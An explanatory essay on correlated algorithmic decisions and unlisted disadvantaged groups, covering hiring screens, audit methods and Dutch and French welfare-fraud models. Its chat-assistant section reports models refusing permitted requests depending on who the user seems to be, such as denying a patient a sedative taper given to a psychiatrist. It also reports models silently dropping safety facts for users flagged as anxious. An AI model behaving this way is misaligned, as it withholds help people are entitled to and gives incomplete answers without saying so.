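*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three commercial systems from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft on each of eleven datasets. The share of cases that all three got wrong ranged from 0.2 to 18.1 per cent. The table shows three of the datasets. If the systems were independent, the expected share would be the product of their three error rates.

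| Task and dataset | Errors of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (EXPW) | 27.2%, 34.8%, 37.8% | 3.6% | 18.1% |
| Opinions in reviews (YELP) | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Spoken commands (AMNIST) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% |

Improving one system did little for the cases that all three got wrong. On average, only 10 per cent of a system's gains were on cases that both of the others had failed, although those cases made up 27 per cent of the possible gains. In one comparison, an Amazon system made 303 improvements, none of them on cases that the other two had also got wrong.

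These errors involve photographs, recordings and reviews, not decisions about jobs or loans. The researchers also compared skin-disease models with dermatologists, whose successes and failures overlapped even more than the models' did, so this kind of agreement is not unique to machines. But the models' results overlapped more for darker skin, while the dermatologists' overlap was the same for all skin tones.

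### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about real decisions. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants using online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. A model compares how an applicant plays with how current employees play, then either recommends the applicant or doesn't. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applicants. The researchers treat these applicants as rejected because employers were unlikely to consider them further.

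Of the people who applied for exactly four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation. If each decision had been independent and every position had rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8 per cent, about 3 per cent would have got none (0.418 to the power of four). Of those who applied for exactly ten, 4 per cent got none, compared with about one in 6,000 on the same rough calculation. This second difference is proportionally larger but less reliable, because only 522 people applied for ten positions and about 21 of them got no recommendation, whereas more than 35,000 people applied for four.

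The researchers compare these figures with an earlier experiment, in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants who heard back from no company was close to what independent decisions would produce. The researchers suggest that the excess of repeated rejections may therefore be distinctive of centralised screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing apart from traits such as race and age, which gave employers less reason to reject the same people. Real applicants differ more, and several careful employers might all turn down the same unsuitable person without sharing any software.

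Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. But pymetrics ran each of 939 applicants through 495 models for them, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52. So none of them was unsuitable for everything by the models' standards, though someone whom nine in ten models reject will often be rejected everywhere they actually apply. In a further simulation, applicants tried only models connected to the ones they had faced. They needed 25 attempts to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

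The people who were repeatedly rejected may well form an inferred cluster, because the models assessed them on largely the same games. The study does not describe what these people have in common, and the researchers warn that repeated rejections will not always follow race, age or sex.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Employers that avoid a shared vendor by using different language models to read applications may still get similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

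They then simulated hiring with real résumés, with each of 20 firms interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people independently at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. If the firms all used the same model and job description, 75 per cent would get none. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20 per cent got none, so variety helped a good deal but still left far more people without an interview than independent rankings would.

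Two papers from 2026 also found correlated errors, although in forecasting and not hiring. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions, though some of this may reflect questions whose answers had leaked into the training data. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. If more accurate models make more similar errors, as Kim and colleagues found, the newer models now available to companies may agree even more.

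All these comparisons depend on what counts as independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models may agree simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two lenders decide separately, and half of the applicants have a 19 per cent chance of rejection by each lender while the other half have a 1 per cent chance. Each lender rejects 10 per cent overall, so multiplying these rates predicts that both will reject 1 per cent of applicants. They will actually both reject 1.8 per cent, because the same applicants face the higher risk at each lender. An H of 1.8 can therefore arise without shared software, and with more lenders it could be much higher.

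### Whether the same people lose every time

Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared model need not exclude more people. Suppose 100 people compete for 90 jobs. Ten will end up without a job whether the firms share one ranking or use 90 different ones. Even with a shared ranking, someone the first firm rejects may be the next firm's top remaining choice, because the first firm's favourite has already been hired.

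They also think it is far from clear that a shared model puts socially salient groups at greater risk. If every firm uses the same biased ranking, a whole group could end up in the bottom ten. But when firms use different rankings, people can still end up jobless even if no firm ranks them low. For example, a candidate who is second on every list gets no job if each firm hires a different favourite. Discrimination may also be easier to detect when a single algorithm produces all the results.

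Simulations by Kim and colleagues support part of this. When the number of jobs was fixed, successful applicants got jobs at firms they liked better if the firms shared one model. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people with the time to apply everywhere. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

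The argument about numbers applies better to jobs than to loans. A lender that rejects everyone born on a Tuesday does not have to lend to others instead, so a shared model can reduce the number of people who get credit.

The argument also doesn't settle whether disadvantage is abiding. Suppose the 100 people compete again every year, and ten are left jobless each time. If one shared ranking never changes, they are the same ten every year. If the rankings are random and unrelated from year to year, any one person has a one in a thousand chance of being jobless three years in a row. Only the unchanging ranking creates a group that Khaitan would recognise. Hedden and Raghavan note that a shared model need not stay fixed, since firms often experiment with their algorithms. How long the disadvantage lasts would then depend on how often the model changes, and by how much.

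The hiring vendor stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any application within 330 days, so one poor performance could hurt a person's chances with several employers. But the hiring data cover only one area of life. To learn whether the same people also struggle to get loans and housing, researchers would have to link records that employers, lenders and landlords keep separately. EEO-1 reports can't even be used to link applicants across employers, because they contain only anonymous totals for each company's staff.

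## Finding disadvantaged clusters without a list of groups

An auditor who has one company's records can search them for people who do badly, without deciding beforehand which groups to compare. The available methods form groups in different ways, but with any of them, a search through enough groups will nearly always find one that seems badly treated, even if the model treats people at random.

### Hierarchical bias-aware clustering

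The computer scientists Joanna Misztal-Radecka and Bipin Indurkhya published this method in 2021 to find users whom recommendation systems serve badly. Holstege and colleagues adapted it for audits and added statistical tests. Their version works like this:

1. The auditor chooses a bias metric, such as whether the model labels someone high risk, and a minimum cluster size.
2. The auditor sets some records aside for testing, and the program puts everyone in the remaining records into one cluster.
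3. The program picks the cluster in which the metric varies most and splits it into two clusters of people with similar data.
4. It keeps the split only if both new clusters reach the minimum size. It then returns to step 3 with a cluster it has not yet tried, until none is left.
5. The program assigns each person in the records set aside to the cluster they most resemble.
6. The auditor tests, on these fresh records, whether each cluster's average differs from that of everyone else.

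The program measures variation by the standard deviation, which for a yes-or-no metric is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people with a yes. It is 0.5 for a cluster in which the model labels half the people high risk, and 0.17 for one in which it labels 3 per cent high risk. The program tries to split the first cluster before the second, because a cluster with mixed results may contain one group that does well and another that does badly.

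The published procedure also requires at least one of the two new clusters to have an average at least as high as the old cluster's. Every split meets this condition, because the average of a whole lies between the averages of its parts. In practice, the minimum cluster size determines when the splitting stops.

The bias metric only affects which cluster the program splits. The program divides the people in that cluster by comparing their data, for instance by counting the features on which two people differ. The method is therefore good at finding broad groups whose members are alike in many ways, but it may miss people who share a single detail. In the hiring example, the applicants whom the tool treated badly had only their browser in common. If the records hold twenty features, two applicants with different browsers may still match on the other nineteen. The program could easily scatter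 the browser's users across several clusters, and the cluster averages would hide the gap.

### Searching every combination of attributes

Another approach is to search all the groups that a simple rule can define. Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues proposed this in 2018 because a model can treat the sexes equally and the races equally while treating people of a particular sex and race badly. *Towards Auditing Unsupervised Learning Algorithms and Human Processes For Fairness* (Davidson and Ravi, 2022) gives the example of an employer who makes a fair share of job offers to women and to married people but none to married women.

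Kearns and colleagues multiply a group's share of the population by the gap between its rate and the overall rate, and they require the result to stay below a tolerance that the auditor sets. The browser's users make up 15 per cent of applicants, and the tool selects 8 per cent of them against 20 per cent overall, which gives 0.15 × 0.12 = 0.018. If ten applicants, 1 per cent of the total, come from one village and the tool rejects them all, their result is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. A tolerance of 0.01 would flag the browser's users but not the village's applicants. Weighting by group size has a statistical reason, since ten rejections in a row are not very surprising when the tool rejects 80 per cent of people anyway, but the auditor has still decided that small groups matter less.

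The number of possible groups grows very fast with the number of attributes. For each of twenty yes-or-no attributes, a rule can require a yes, require a no or ignore the attribute, so there are 3²⁰ possible rules, or about 3.5 billion. Davidson and Ravi proved that even their basic version of the search is computationally intractable, which means no known method is guaranteed to finish it quickly for every large dataset, so auditors use shortcuts. Kearns and colleagues train a second model to predict who gets bad decisions, and treat the people it picks out as a candidate group. Davidson and Ravi use an optimisation program to find the shortest description of an under-represented group. They tried this on California's 53 congressional districts, using 13 protected characteristics.

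They also point out that a company may struggle to fix what the search finds, because moving a few people to help one combination can harm another.

These methods were designed for protected characteristics, but the mathematics works just as well for attributes such as someone's browser or the hour they apply. The auditor still has to list the attributes, though not the groups.

### Multicalibration

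Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, also in 2018, applied the same idea to the accuracy of predictions. A model is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 10 per cent risk of default, about 10 per cent default. Their standard, multicalibration, requires this within every group that the chosen rules can define, as well as overall.

Suppose a lender's model gives a 10 per cent risk of default to 1,000 applicants whose phones are active at three in the morning, and 100 of them default. The model is calibrated for these applicants as a whole. But if 500 of them are night-shift nurses, and only 20 of the nurses default, the true rates are 4 per cent for the nurses and 16 per cent for the others. A multicalibration program looks for a group whose predicted and true rates differ, moves the group's predictions towards the true rate and searches again. Each correction makes the predictions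 more accurate overall, so the process eventually ends.

The method helps the nurses even if nobody suspected beforehand that they were a group, as long as the records contain something that distinguishes them. It does not help a group whose risk the model already estimates correctly. The customers who had to pay a 1,000-euro electricity deposit did have a 5 per cent chance of leaving a debt, so that prediction would pass a multicalibration audit. Their complaint is about the size of the deposit, which the audit does not test.

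### Slice discovery

Images and recordings have no columns such as "browser" or "age" to group them by. Slice discovery methods instead look for sets of examples, called slices, on which a model makes unusually many errors. A typical method turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar numbers. It then groups misclassified images with similar numbers and tries to describe what they share. Domino, a 2022 method, produces these descriptions automatically.

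Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, and colleagues reported in 2020 that a model for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays did much worse on patients without a chest drain. Doctors insert the drain to treat a collapsed lung, so the model worked best on patients doctors had already diagnosed. Patients without a chest drain are not a protected group under discrimination law, and an audit by age, sex and ethnicity could easily miss them.

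Slice discovery is the most promising of these methods for incomprehensible clusters because it can find a group before anyone can describe it. Describing the group is a separate step, and if it fails, the auditor will know that a set of people fares badly but not what they have in common.

### False alarms

Suppose an auditor tests 100 clusters at the usual 5 per cent level and the model treats them all alike. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent.

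The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of tests. With 100 clusters, each gap has to be significant at the 0.05 per cent level. The browser gap is, because chance would produce it in fewer than one in ten thousand audits. If the auditor had tested all 3.5 billion combinations, the threshold would be about one in 70 billion, and the gap would not be significant.

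Still, evidence builds up quickly as the data grow. With the same selection rates but about 3,000 applicants instead of 1,000, the browser gap would pass even that threshold. The size of the groups is a harder limit. A typical rule among the 3.5 billion mentions 13 of the twenty attributes. If each attribute splits people evenly and independently, a sample of 8,000 applicants would contain about one person who fits the rule, which is too few for any test to show much.

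If an auditor forms clusters and tests them on the same people, correcting for the number of tests is not enough, because the clustering may have grouped together people who had bad outcomes by chance. Holstege and colleagues checked this on 1,000 artificial datasets in which the metric had no real connection with any group. The clusters differed in the data used to form them, but not in fresh data. Testing on fresh data with the Bonferroni correction kept false alarms within 5 per cent, but in a second set of simulations it also missed more of the real differences.

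Holding records back makes it much harder for a small audit to detect a gap. If the auditor sets aside a fifth of the 1,000 applicants, the held-back sample will include about 30 of the browser's users, of whom the tool selected two or three. The gap in that sample would probably not be statistically significant, even without a correction. A large lender has enough records to hold some back, but an employer with a few hundred applicants may have to test a handful of clusters that it chose in advance.

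The auditor also has to decide what counts as a real difference. A model trained on pure noise will still find patterns in it and give some people lower scores as a result. Holstege and colleagues offer a permutation test that shuffles the true outcomes many times and checks whether the observed gap is larger than the gaps that noise produces. The test suits an auditor who wants to know whether the model has learned something real. It could mislead an auditor who is looking for arbitrary treatment, because it may fail to flag a group that the model scores lower for no reason, even though those people have still lost out.

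### Some cluster is always worst off

Suppose a tool gives each of 1,000 applicants the same 20 per cent chance of selection, and an auditor divides them at random into twenty groups of 50. On average, the lowest selection rate among the groups will be about 10 per cent and the highest about 31 per cent. Chance alone therefore produces an impact ratio of roughly a third, far below the four-fifths threshold.

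Statistical tests can filter out differences like these, but real ones will remain. A lender uses a model to treat people differently, so a search of its records should find a cluster that gets worse terms. Whether those terms are unfair depends on the reasons for them, which are not in the data.

The auditor's own choices affect which cluster comes out worst:

- The features decide who can count as similar. If nobody recorded night shifts or anything related to them, the nurses will never appear as a cluster.
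- The metric decides what counts as doing badly. A benefits agency might label two groups high risk equally often but be wrong about one of them far more often.
- The minimum size decides who is too few to notice. A minimum of 5,000 will always miss a group of 4,000, however badly it fares.

A search without a list of groups therefore still involves judgements about which people and which harms matter. In Davidson and Ravi's method, for instance, an expert can judge an example of unfairness acceptable and tell the program to look for others.

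### The Dutch student-grant audit

Holstege and colleagues tested the clustering method on a case where they already knew the answer. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used a formula to help decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The formula added points for age and for distance from the parents' address, then multiplied the total by a factor for the type of education. Students with 60 points or more counted as high risk. A 20-year-old living eight kilometres from their parents would normally get 65 × 1.2 = 78 points in the lowest levels of vocational training, but only 65 × 0.8 = 52 at university.

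In 2014 the grant went to 248,649 students. The researchers removed 34,050 whose risk the formula had left unknown, for instance because it lacked their distance from home. They grouped the other 214,599 into three clusters by education, age and distance, using 80 per cent of the records to form the clusters and the rest to test them.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
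| Labelled high risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Estimated non-European background | 10% | 17% | 41% |
| Typical members | University students living far from home | Students in higher professional education | Vocational students living near their parents |

The differences also appeared in the 42,920 records set aside. The formula labelled 49.5 per cent of cluster 3 high risk, compared with 14.0 per cent of everyone else. Cluster 2's rate was only two percentage points below the rest, but this was statistically significant because there were so many students.

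DUO had no data on individual students' origins, so the researchers estimated the last percentages from government statistics on each combination of education, age and distance. "Non-European" here means that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe. The rounded figures imply that about 35 per cent of students with a non-European background were in cluster 3, compared with about 12 per cent of the others. So a program with no information about ethnicity found a cluster in which these students were over-represented. An earlier audit, which had access to statistics on origin, had already found the disparity. In 2024 the Dutch education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced a 61-million-euro compensation plan.

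The data for 2019 gave a similar result, though by then only vocational students could newly claim the grant. The program split 38,976 students into two clusters. In one, the formula labelled 17 per cent of students high risk, and an estimated 14 per cent had a non-European background. In the other, those figures were 46 and 36 per cent.

This test was easy because the researchers clustered students by the same three characteristics that the formula used, which allow only 160 combinations. Anyone with the scoring table could have seen that the formula disadvantaged vocational students who lived near their parents. Finding such clusters would be much harder if the model used hundreds of features, some of them irrelevant, or if the auditor did not know which features it used.

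The audit also did not show that the formula had harmed an unlisted group. Cluster 3 was a proxy for ethnic origin, and the researchers used that link to show that the method had found something important. About 59 per cent of the cluster had a Dutch or other European background. If origin made no further difference within the cluster, these students were labelled high-risk at the cluster's average rate. They might have their own complaint about unequal scrutiny. To assess it, an auditor would need to know how often the label was wrong, but DUO had checked the facts for only 3,179 students.

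Comparing students by cluster reveals a disparity that comparing them by origin would understate. If origin made no difference within clusters, the formula would have labelled about 28 per cent of students with a non-European background and 18 per cent of the others as high risk. That gap is 10 percentage points, compared with 47 between clusters 1 and 3.

### Chat assistants

A chat assistant can give different answers to people with different backgrounds, even though it does not usually accept or reject anyone. It may have information about a user, such as that they are a nurse or have a dog, from earlier in the conversation or from a note it saved weeks ago. Users with the same note or the same kind of conversation are an inferred cluster if the assistant treats them alike. Researchers usually study this by asking the same question repeatedly and changing only the information the assistant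 has about the user.

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, placed 8,011 real conversations before questions to Llama 3 and Qwen3 about health, law, politics, benefits and pay. In some of these areas, the models' answers to more than half of the questions varied with the ethnicity or gender of the speaker in the preceding conversation.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, largely repeated the experiment with three other models and a further 26,521 conversations, and found tiny gaps between demographic groups. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the most distinct groups were $342 apart on average and $883 at most. On yes-or-no questions, at most two answers in fifty differed.

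The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they used different measures. Kearney and colleagues measured small shifts in the probability of a yes and counted the questions on which a shift was statistically significant. For health and law, they had also picked the questions about which each model was least certain. Neplenbroek and colleagues counted the answers the models gave. A drop from a 70 to a 66 per cent chance of saying yes is a change by the first measure but usually not by the second.

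### Pets, luxury travel and football

Answers varied far more between individual conversations than between demographic groups. Recommended salaries for the same question about the same job differed by up to $20,000 from one conversation to another. The topic of the earlier conversation was the best predictor. Users who had talked about luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, and those who had talked about budgets or looking for work got lower ones. Users who had discussed pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor.

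These are close to Wachter's examples of unlisted groups, such as dog owners. Some topics are partly proxies for demographic features. Younger people, for example, talk more about job searches and get slightly lower salary recommendations as a result. But topic mattered mostly for other reasons, since adding topics to the researchers' statistical model typically reduced the influence of demographic features by only about 15 per cent.

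The size of the effect is easy to exaggerate. In one model, Gemma 3, recommended salaries differed by about 1,680 dollars on average between two users who had discussed different topics, and by about 1,500 between two who had discussed the same topic. But those topics were broad, and narrower ones predicted answers better. The experiment also paired conversations with unrelated questions and limited the models' answers to one word or a number. In ordinary use, a person who asks about pay after planning a holiday may get a longer and more careful reply. The researchers also did not assign topics at random, and people who talk about pets may write differently in other ways.

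*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) tested the effect of a hobby, supporting an American football team, more directly, but on an old model, GPT-3.5. Each test introduced an imaginary user and then made a request that the model sometimes refused. When users described themselves as conservative, the model refused 44 per cent of right-leaning political requests and 68 per cent of left-leaning ones. For liberals, it refused 76 per cent of right-leaning requests and 40 per cent of left-leaning ones. Team loyalty acted partly as a proxy for politics, since supporters of teams with more conservative fans got refusals more like those of conservatives, with a correlation of 0.42.

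Fans of the Los Angeles Chargers got more refusals of every kind, which is harder to explain by politics but may be due to chance. Li and colleagues used only five invented fans per team, and two sets of invented users of the same race could differ significantly in how often the model refused to give them forbidden information. With 32 teams, some team's five fans were bound to be refused most often. GPT-3.5 is also several generations behind current models, so the result is better evidence that such a cluster can exist than that Chargers fans are one today.

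### Education and occupation

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. All three models they tested were less accurate on the questions about misconceptions when the biography described someone with little education. Claude Opus, then Anthropic's best model, refused to answer almost 11 per cent of the time when the biography described a foreigner with little education and poor English, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. GPT-4 rarely refused any user. The biographies were close to caricature, which probably made the effect larger.

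For *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) wrote 22 medical cases in two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor. In one case, a patient had ten days left of a sedative that can cause seizures if stopped suddenly, and could not get a new prescription. Claude Opus refused all five times to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, though it warned about the danger and suggested ways to get a prescription. It gave a psychiatrist a schedule all five times.

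In the cases that Gringras examined most closely, models took 13.1 percentage points fewer of the recommended steps for patients than for doctors when a step conflicted with the models' safety training. There was no significant difference on other steps. The study can't show that occupation alone caused this gap, because the patient's and doctor's versions also differed in wording and in at least one clinical detail. The doctor's version also implied that a professional would supervise the treatment, which is arguably a relevant difference. But the refusal still leaves the patient worse off if no doctor is available, which was the point of the scenario.

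*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on emotional understanding, with a profile of either an advantaged or a disadvantaged user in memory. The questions were about other people, so the profile should not have mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9 per cent with no profile, 80.1 per cent with an advantaged user and 77.4 per cent with a disadvantaged one. Adding either profile lowered its score by more than 10 percentage points, while the gap between the two profiles was only 2.7 points. At least one smaller model did better with disadvantaged users. An auditor who compared only the two profiles would have missed the larger drop, which affected both groups.

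### What a saved note leaves out

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five recent models on 100 everyday questions, such as where to put a generator during a power cut. Each question had two or three facts the user needed to know, for example that a generator in a garage can cause carbon monoxide poisoning. The table shows how often an answer left out at least one of these facts, with and without a saved note that the user "prefers short, simple answers".

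| Model | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |

Between 78 and 96 per cent of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing, although the two models that graded them often disagreed about this. Across several kinds of note, answers were 14 percentage points more likely to omit a fact, but only 3 points more likely when Cahyono compared answers of the same length, so differences in length accounted for most of the effect.

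People who ask for short answers should expect less detail, but they did not ask the model to leave out safety warnings. Omissions are harder to justify when the user made no request. When a note said only that the user got anxious about detailed information and was "not good with numbers", three of the five models omitted 7 to 12 points more than they did with irrelevant notes of the same length. DeepSeek's written reasoning often included a decision to leave something out for this user's sake.

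The models also wrote such notes themselves. When a user mentioned being anxious and hopeless with forms during a chat about something like a dinner menu, they saved the trait in 78 to 100 per cent of cases. Four of the five models then omitted more from later answers on other subjects. But when Cahyono compared this with the same chat without the remark, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek, at 8 points. So the evidence that an inferred trait changes later answers is weaker than the evidence that a stated preference does.

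It is also unclear how much the omissions matter. When another model simulated the user and made a plan from each answer, the share of harmful or uninformed plans stayed between 20 and 23 per cent regardless of what was in the notes. That model may have been able to supply the missing facts itself, whereas a person who needed to ask might not. No medical or safety expert checked the questions.

Anxious users may be an unlisted cluster or a proxy for disability, depending on how many of them have an anxiety disorder. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) found that adding an explicit statement about mental health to a user's biography tended to increase refusals of harmful tasks and, in several models, of harmless tasks too. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFTLENS*, found that remembered details such as a user's job, age or disability changed the considerations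 four models gave in their reasoning, even when the final answer looked reasonable.

### The same trait, signalled differently

The results of all these experiments can depend on how researchers tell the assistant about the user. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and direct statements as signals of race. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice on identical questions, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers with some signals and less favourable answers with others. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found differences for non-binary users that did not appear when only a name signalled their gender.

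An auditor who tests "dog owners" has to decide whether that means users who say they own a dog, users who once asked about dog food, or users with a saved note about a dog. The assistant may treat these as three different clusters. Testing each separately gives a more accurate picture, but it triples the number of comparisons and therefore the expected number of false alarms.

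## Single parents and video gamers as test cases

Unlike most clusters, single parents and video gamers are groups that people can name and recognise. Wachter lists both among the groups that discrimination law doesn't protect. That seems right for gamers, but several laws do protect single parents under other names.

### Where the law already reaches single parents

Since 1988, the US Fair Housing Act has prohibited discrimination based on familial status, which means having a child under 18 at home or being pregnant. A landlord who turns away a mother because of her children breaks the law, unless the building qualifies as housing for older people. But the Act protects parents in general, not single parents specifically. If the landlord accepts married couples with children and refuses an unmarried mother, she has to argue that this is sex discrimination or rely on a state law that bans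 marital status discrimination.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lists marital status, but not parenthood, as a protected characteristic. A lender may not lower an applicant's score for being unmarried or guess whether she will have more children, but it may ask how many dependants she has and consider the expense of supporting them. A model that gives low scores to people with one income and two children will therefore give low scores to many single parents, even if it doesn't use marital status. Such a model has been harder to challenge since July 2026, when the federal credit regulation dropped its test for discriminatory effects.

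No EU equality directive lists family status as a protected characteristic, so single parents in the EU depend mainly on the law against sex discrimination. Women head about 80 per cent of single-parent households in France, and 93 to 95 per cent of those that receive family benefits, according to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Mémoire en réplique*, a brief for the organisations suing the French benefits agency. In the US, women also head about four in five single-parent households. A rule that disadvantages single parents will therefore usually put women at a particular disadvantage, and whoever uses it will have to justify it. A 1978 EU directive on social security specifically prohibits indirect sex discrimination based on marital or family status. But it excludes most family benefits, so it may cover only some of what the French agency pays.

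National law can protect more grounds than the EU directives do. French law has 26, including family situation and economic vulnerability, so single parents are a protected group in France. In a country that follows only the directives, they are an inferred cluster that can serve as a proxy for women.

### Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used machine learning to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model file, the source code and the training data, which the city disclosed by accident. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* describes a model of 500 decision trees that used 315 pieces of information, including age, sex, languages and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the recipients the model scored highest. Some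 investigations involved only paperwork, but in others inspectors visited people's homes and reportedly counted the toothbrushes.

The journalists treated the top 10 per cent of scores as high risk and ran two tests on each characteristic. They first compared the scores of real people with and without the characteristic. Then they made two copies of the data, one in which everyone had it and one in which nobody did, and compared the results.

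Parents were almost 1.7 times as common among high scorers as in the data overall. When the journalists changed the data to make everyone a parent of one child, the share of high scorers rose to only 1.09 times its usual level. Most of the excess therefore came from other things that parents tend to have in common, such as past relationships. People with money problems were also 1.7 times as common among high scorers. Age mattered most, and younger people scored higher.

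When the journalists changed only a person's recorded sex, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be rated high risk. But when they compared men and women in a synthetic dataset that resembled the original, men were slightly more likely to be rated high risk, because other characteristics outweighed the effect of sex. An auditor who compared only the overall rates could have concluded that the model treated women well.

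Lighthouse Reports also built a profile of a "financially struggling single mother". A woman with two children, a past two-year relationship and 500 days of money problems was almost three times as likely to get a high score as a man with the opposite characteristics, and the figure was higher still if she was 28. When the journalists gave everyone in the data this profile, more than 28 per cent scored above a threshold that 10 per cent had exceeded before the change.

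This is good evidence about poor mothers but weaker evidence about single parents. The model's variable for being single made little difference to the score. The length of a person's current or most recent relationship did matter, so a mother who still lived with her partner could fit much of the same profile.

The journalists also could not check whether the model was wrong about mothers more often than about others, because they did not know which recipients had broken the rules. About half of the people in the training data had committed some violation, compared with 21 per cent in a random sample. The training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative dataset would have had about 880. Rotterdam's evaluation found the model 50 per cent better than random selection. If that means the people it picked were 1.5 times as likely to have broken the rules as people picked at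 random, about two thirds of them had done nothing wrong.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings. It said it had reached similar conclusions itself, had changed the variables four times, and had suspended the model in 2021 because it could not remove the bias. Its developers had written a script to check whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented, but the city told the journalists it had never used the script. The script would have missed the gap for parents anyway, because it didn't compare parents with other people.

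Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified the bias before it used the model if it had examined the model's categories in light of Dutch welfare history. That seems plausible for mothers, since welfare offices have long taken an interest in whether they live alone. But this approach would not help find a cluster that has no such history.

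### The French family-benefits model

The evidence on single parents is stronger in France. Cnaf, the national family-benefits fund, oversees local offices that pay 13.8 million households. Each month a model scores these households by the risk that they were overpaid by more than 600 euros over six months. Cnaf introduced a new version in January 2026 and for the first time published the source code of the model in use.

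The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies a household's odds of an overpayment by a fixed number, the odds ratio, for each characteristic. An odds ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A household with a 10 per cent risk has odds of 1 to 9, and an odds ratio of 1.9 makes them 1.9 to 9, which is a risk of about 17 per cent.

The table shows some of the values that *Mémoire en observations* (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, 2026) takes from the published documents. One set of values applies to months before the government began filling in recipients' income statements for them, and the other to later months.

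| Characteristic | Earlier months | Later months |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance payments for a child are possible | 1.9 | Not used |
| Child over 19 in the household | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Benefits of 200 to 1,400 euros a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Benefits above 1,400 euros a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| In-work benefit above 250 euros a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Two or more changes in entitlement to minimum income | 1.3 | 1.8 |
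| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Single parenthood is not one of these characteristics, and one of them, having a partner without work, can raise only couples' scores. But a working mother who has separated from her child's father could easily have three others: possible maintenance payments, moderate benefits and a large in-work benefit. For the earlier months, these three multiply her odds by 1.9 × 1.5 × 2.7, or about 7.7.

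Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains that the agency left out nationality, gender and address to reduce the risk of discrimination. The 2014 version explicitly used separation, with an odds ratio of 1.85 for people recently widowed, divorced or separated. The new list of variables does not include it.

Leaving out sensitive variables seems to have made little difference to single parents. They made up 43 per cent of the top 5 per cent of scores under the previous, 2018 model. Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025) gives figures for the new model of 43 per cent in the earlier months and 40 per cent in the later months.

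### Twice the overpayments and five times the checks

Single parents were 16 per cent of recipient households in 2024 but accounted for 49 per cent of the about 160,000 checks that high scores triggered. That is about 3.6 checks for every 100 single-parent households and 0.7 for every 100 others, a fivefold difference.

Single parents were five times as likely to face a check, partly because their files contain more overpayments. Cnaf found a long-running overpayment in 31 per cent of their files, compared with 18 per cent of all files, which implies about 15.5 per cent for everyone else. Single parents were therefore twice as likely to have been overpaid, a smaller gap than the one in checks.

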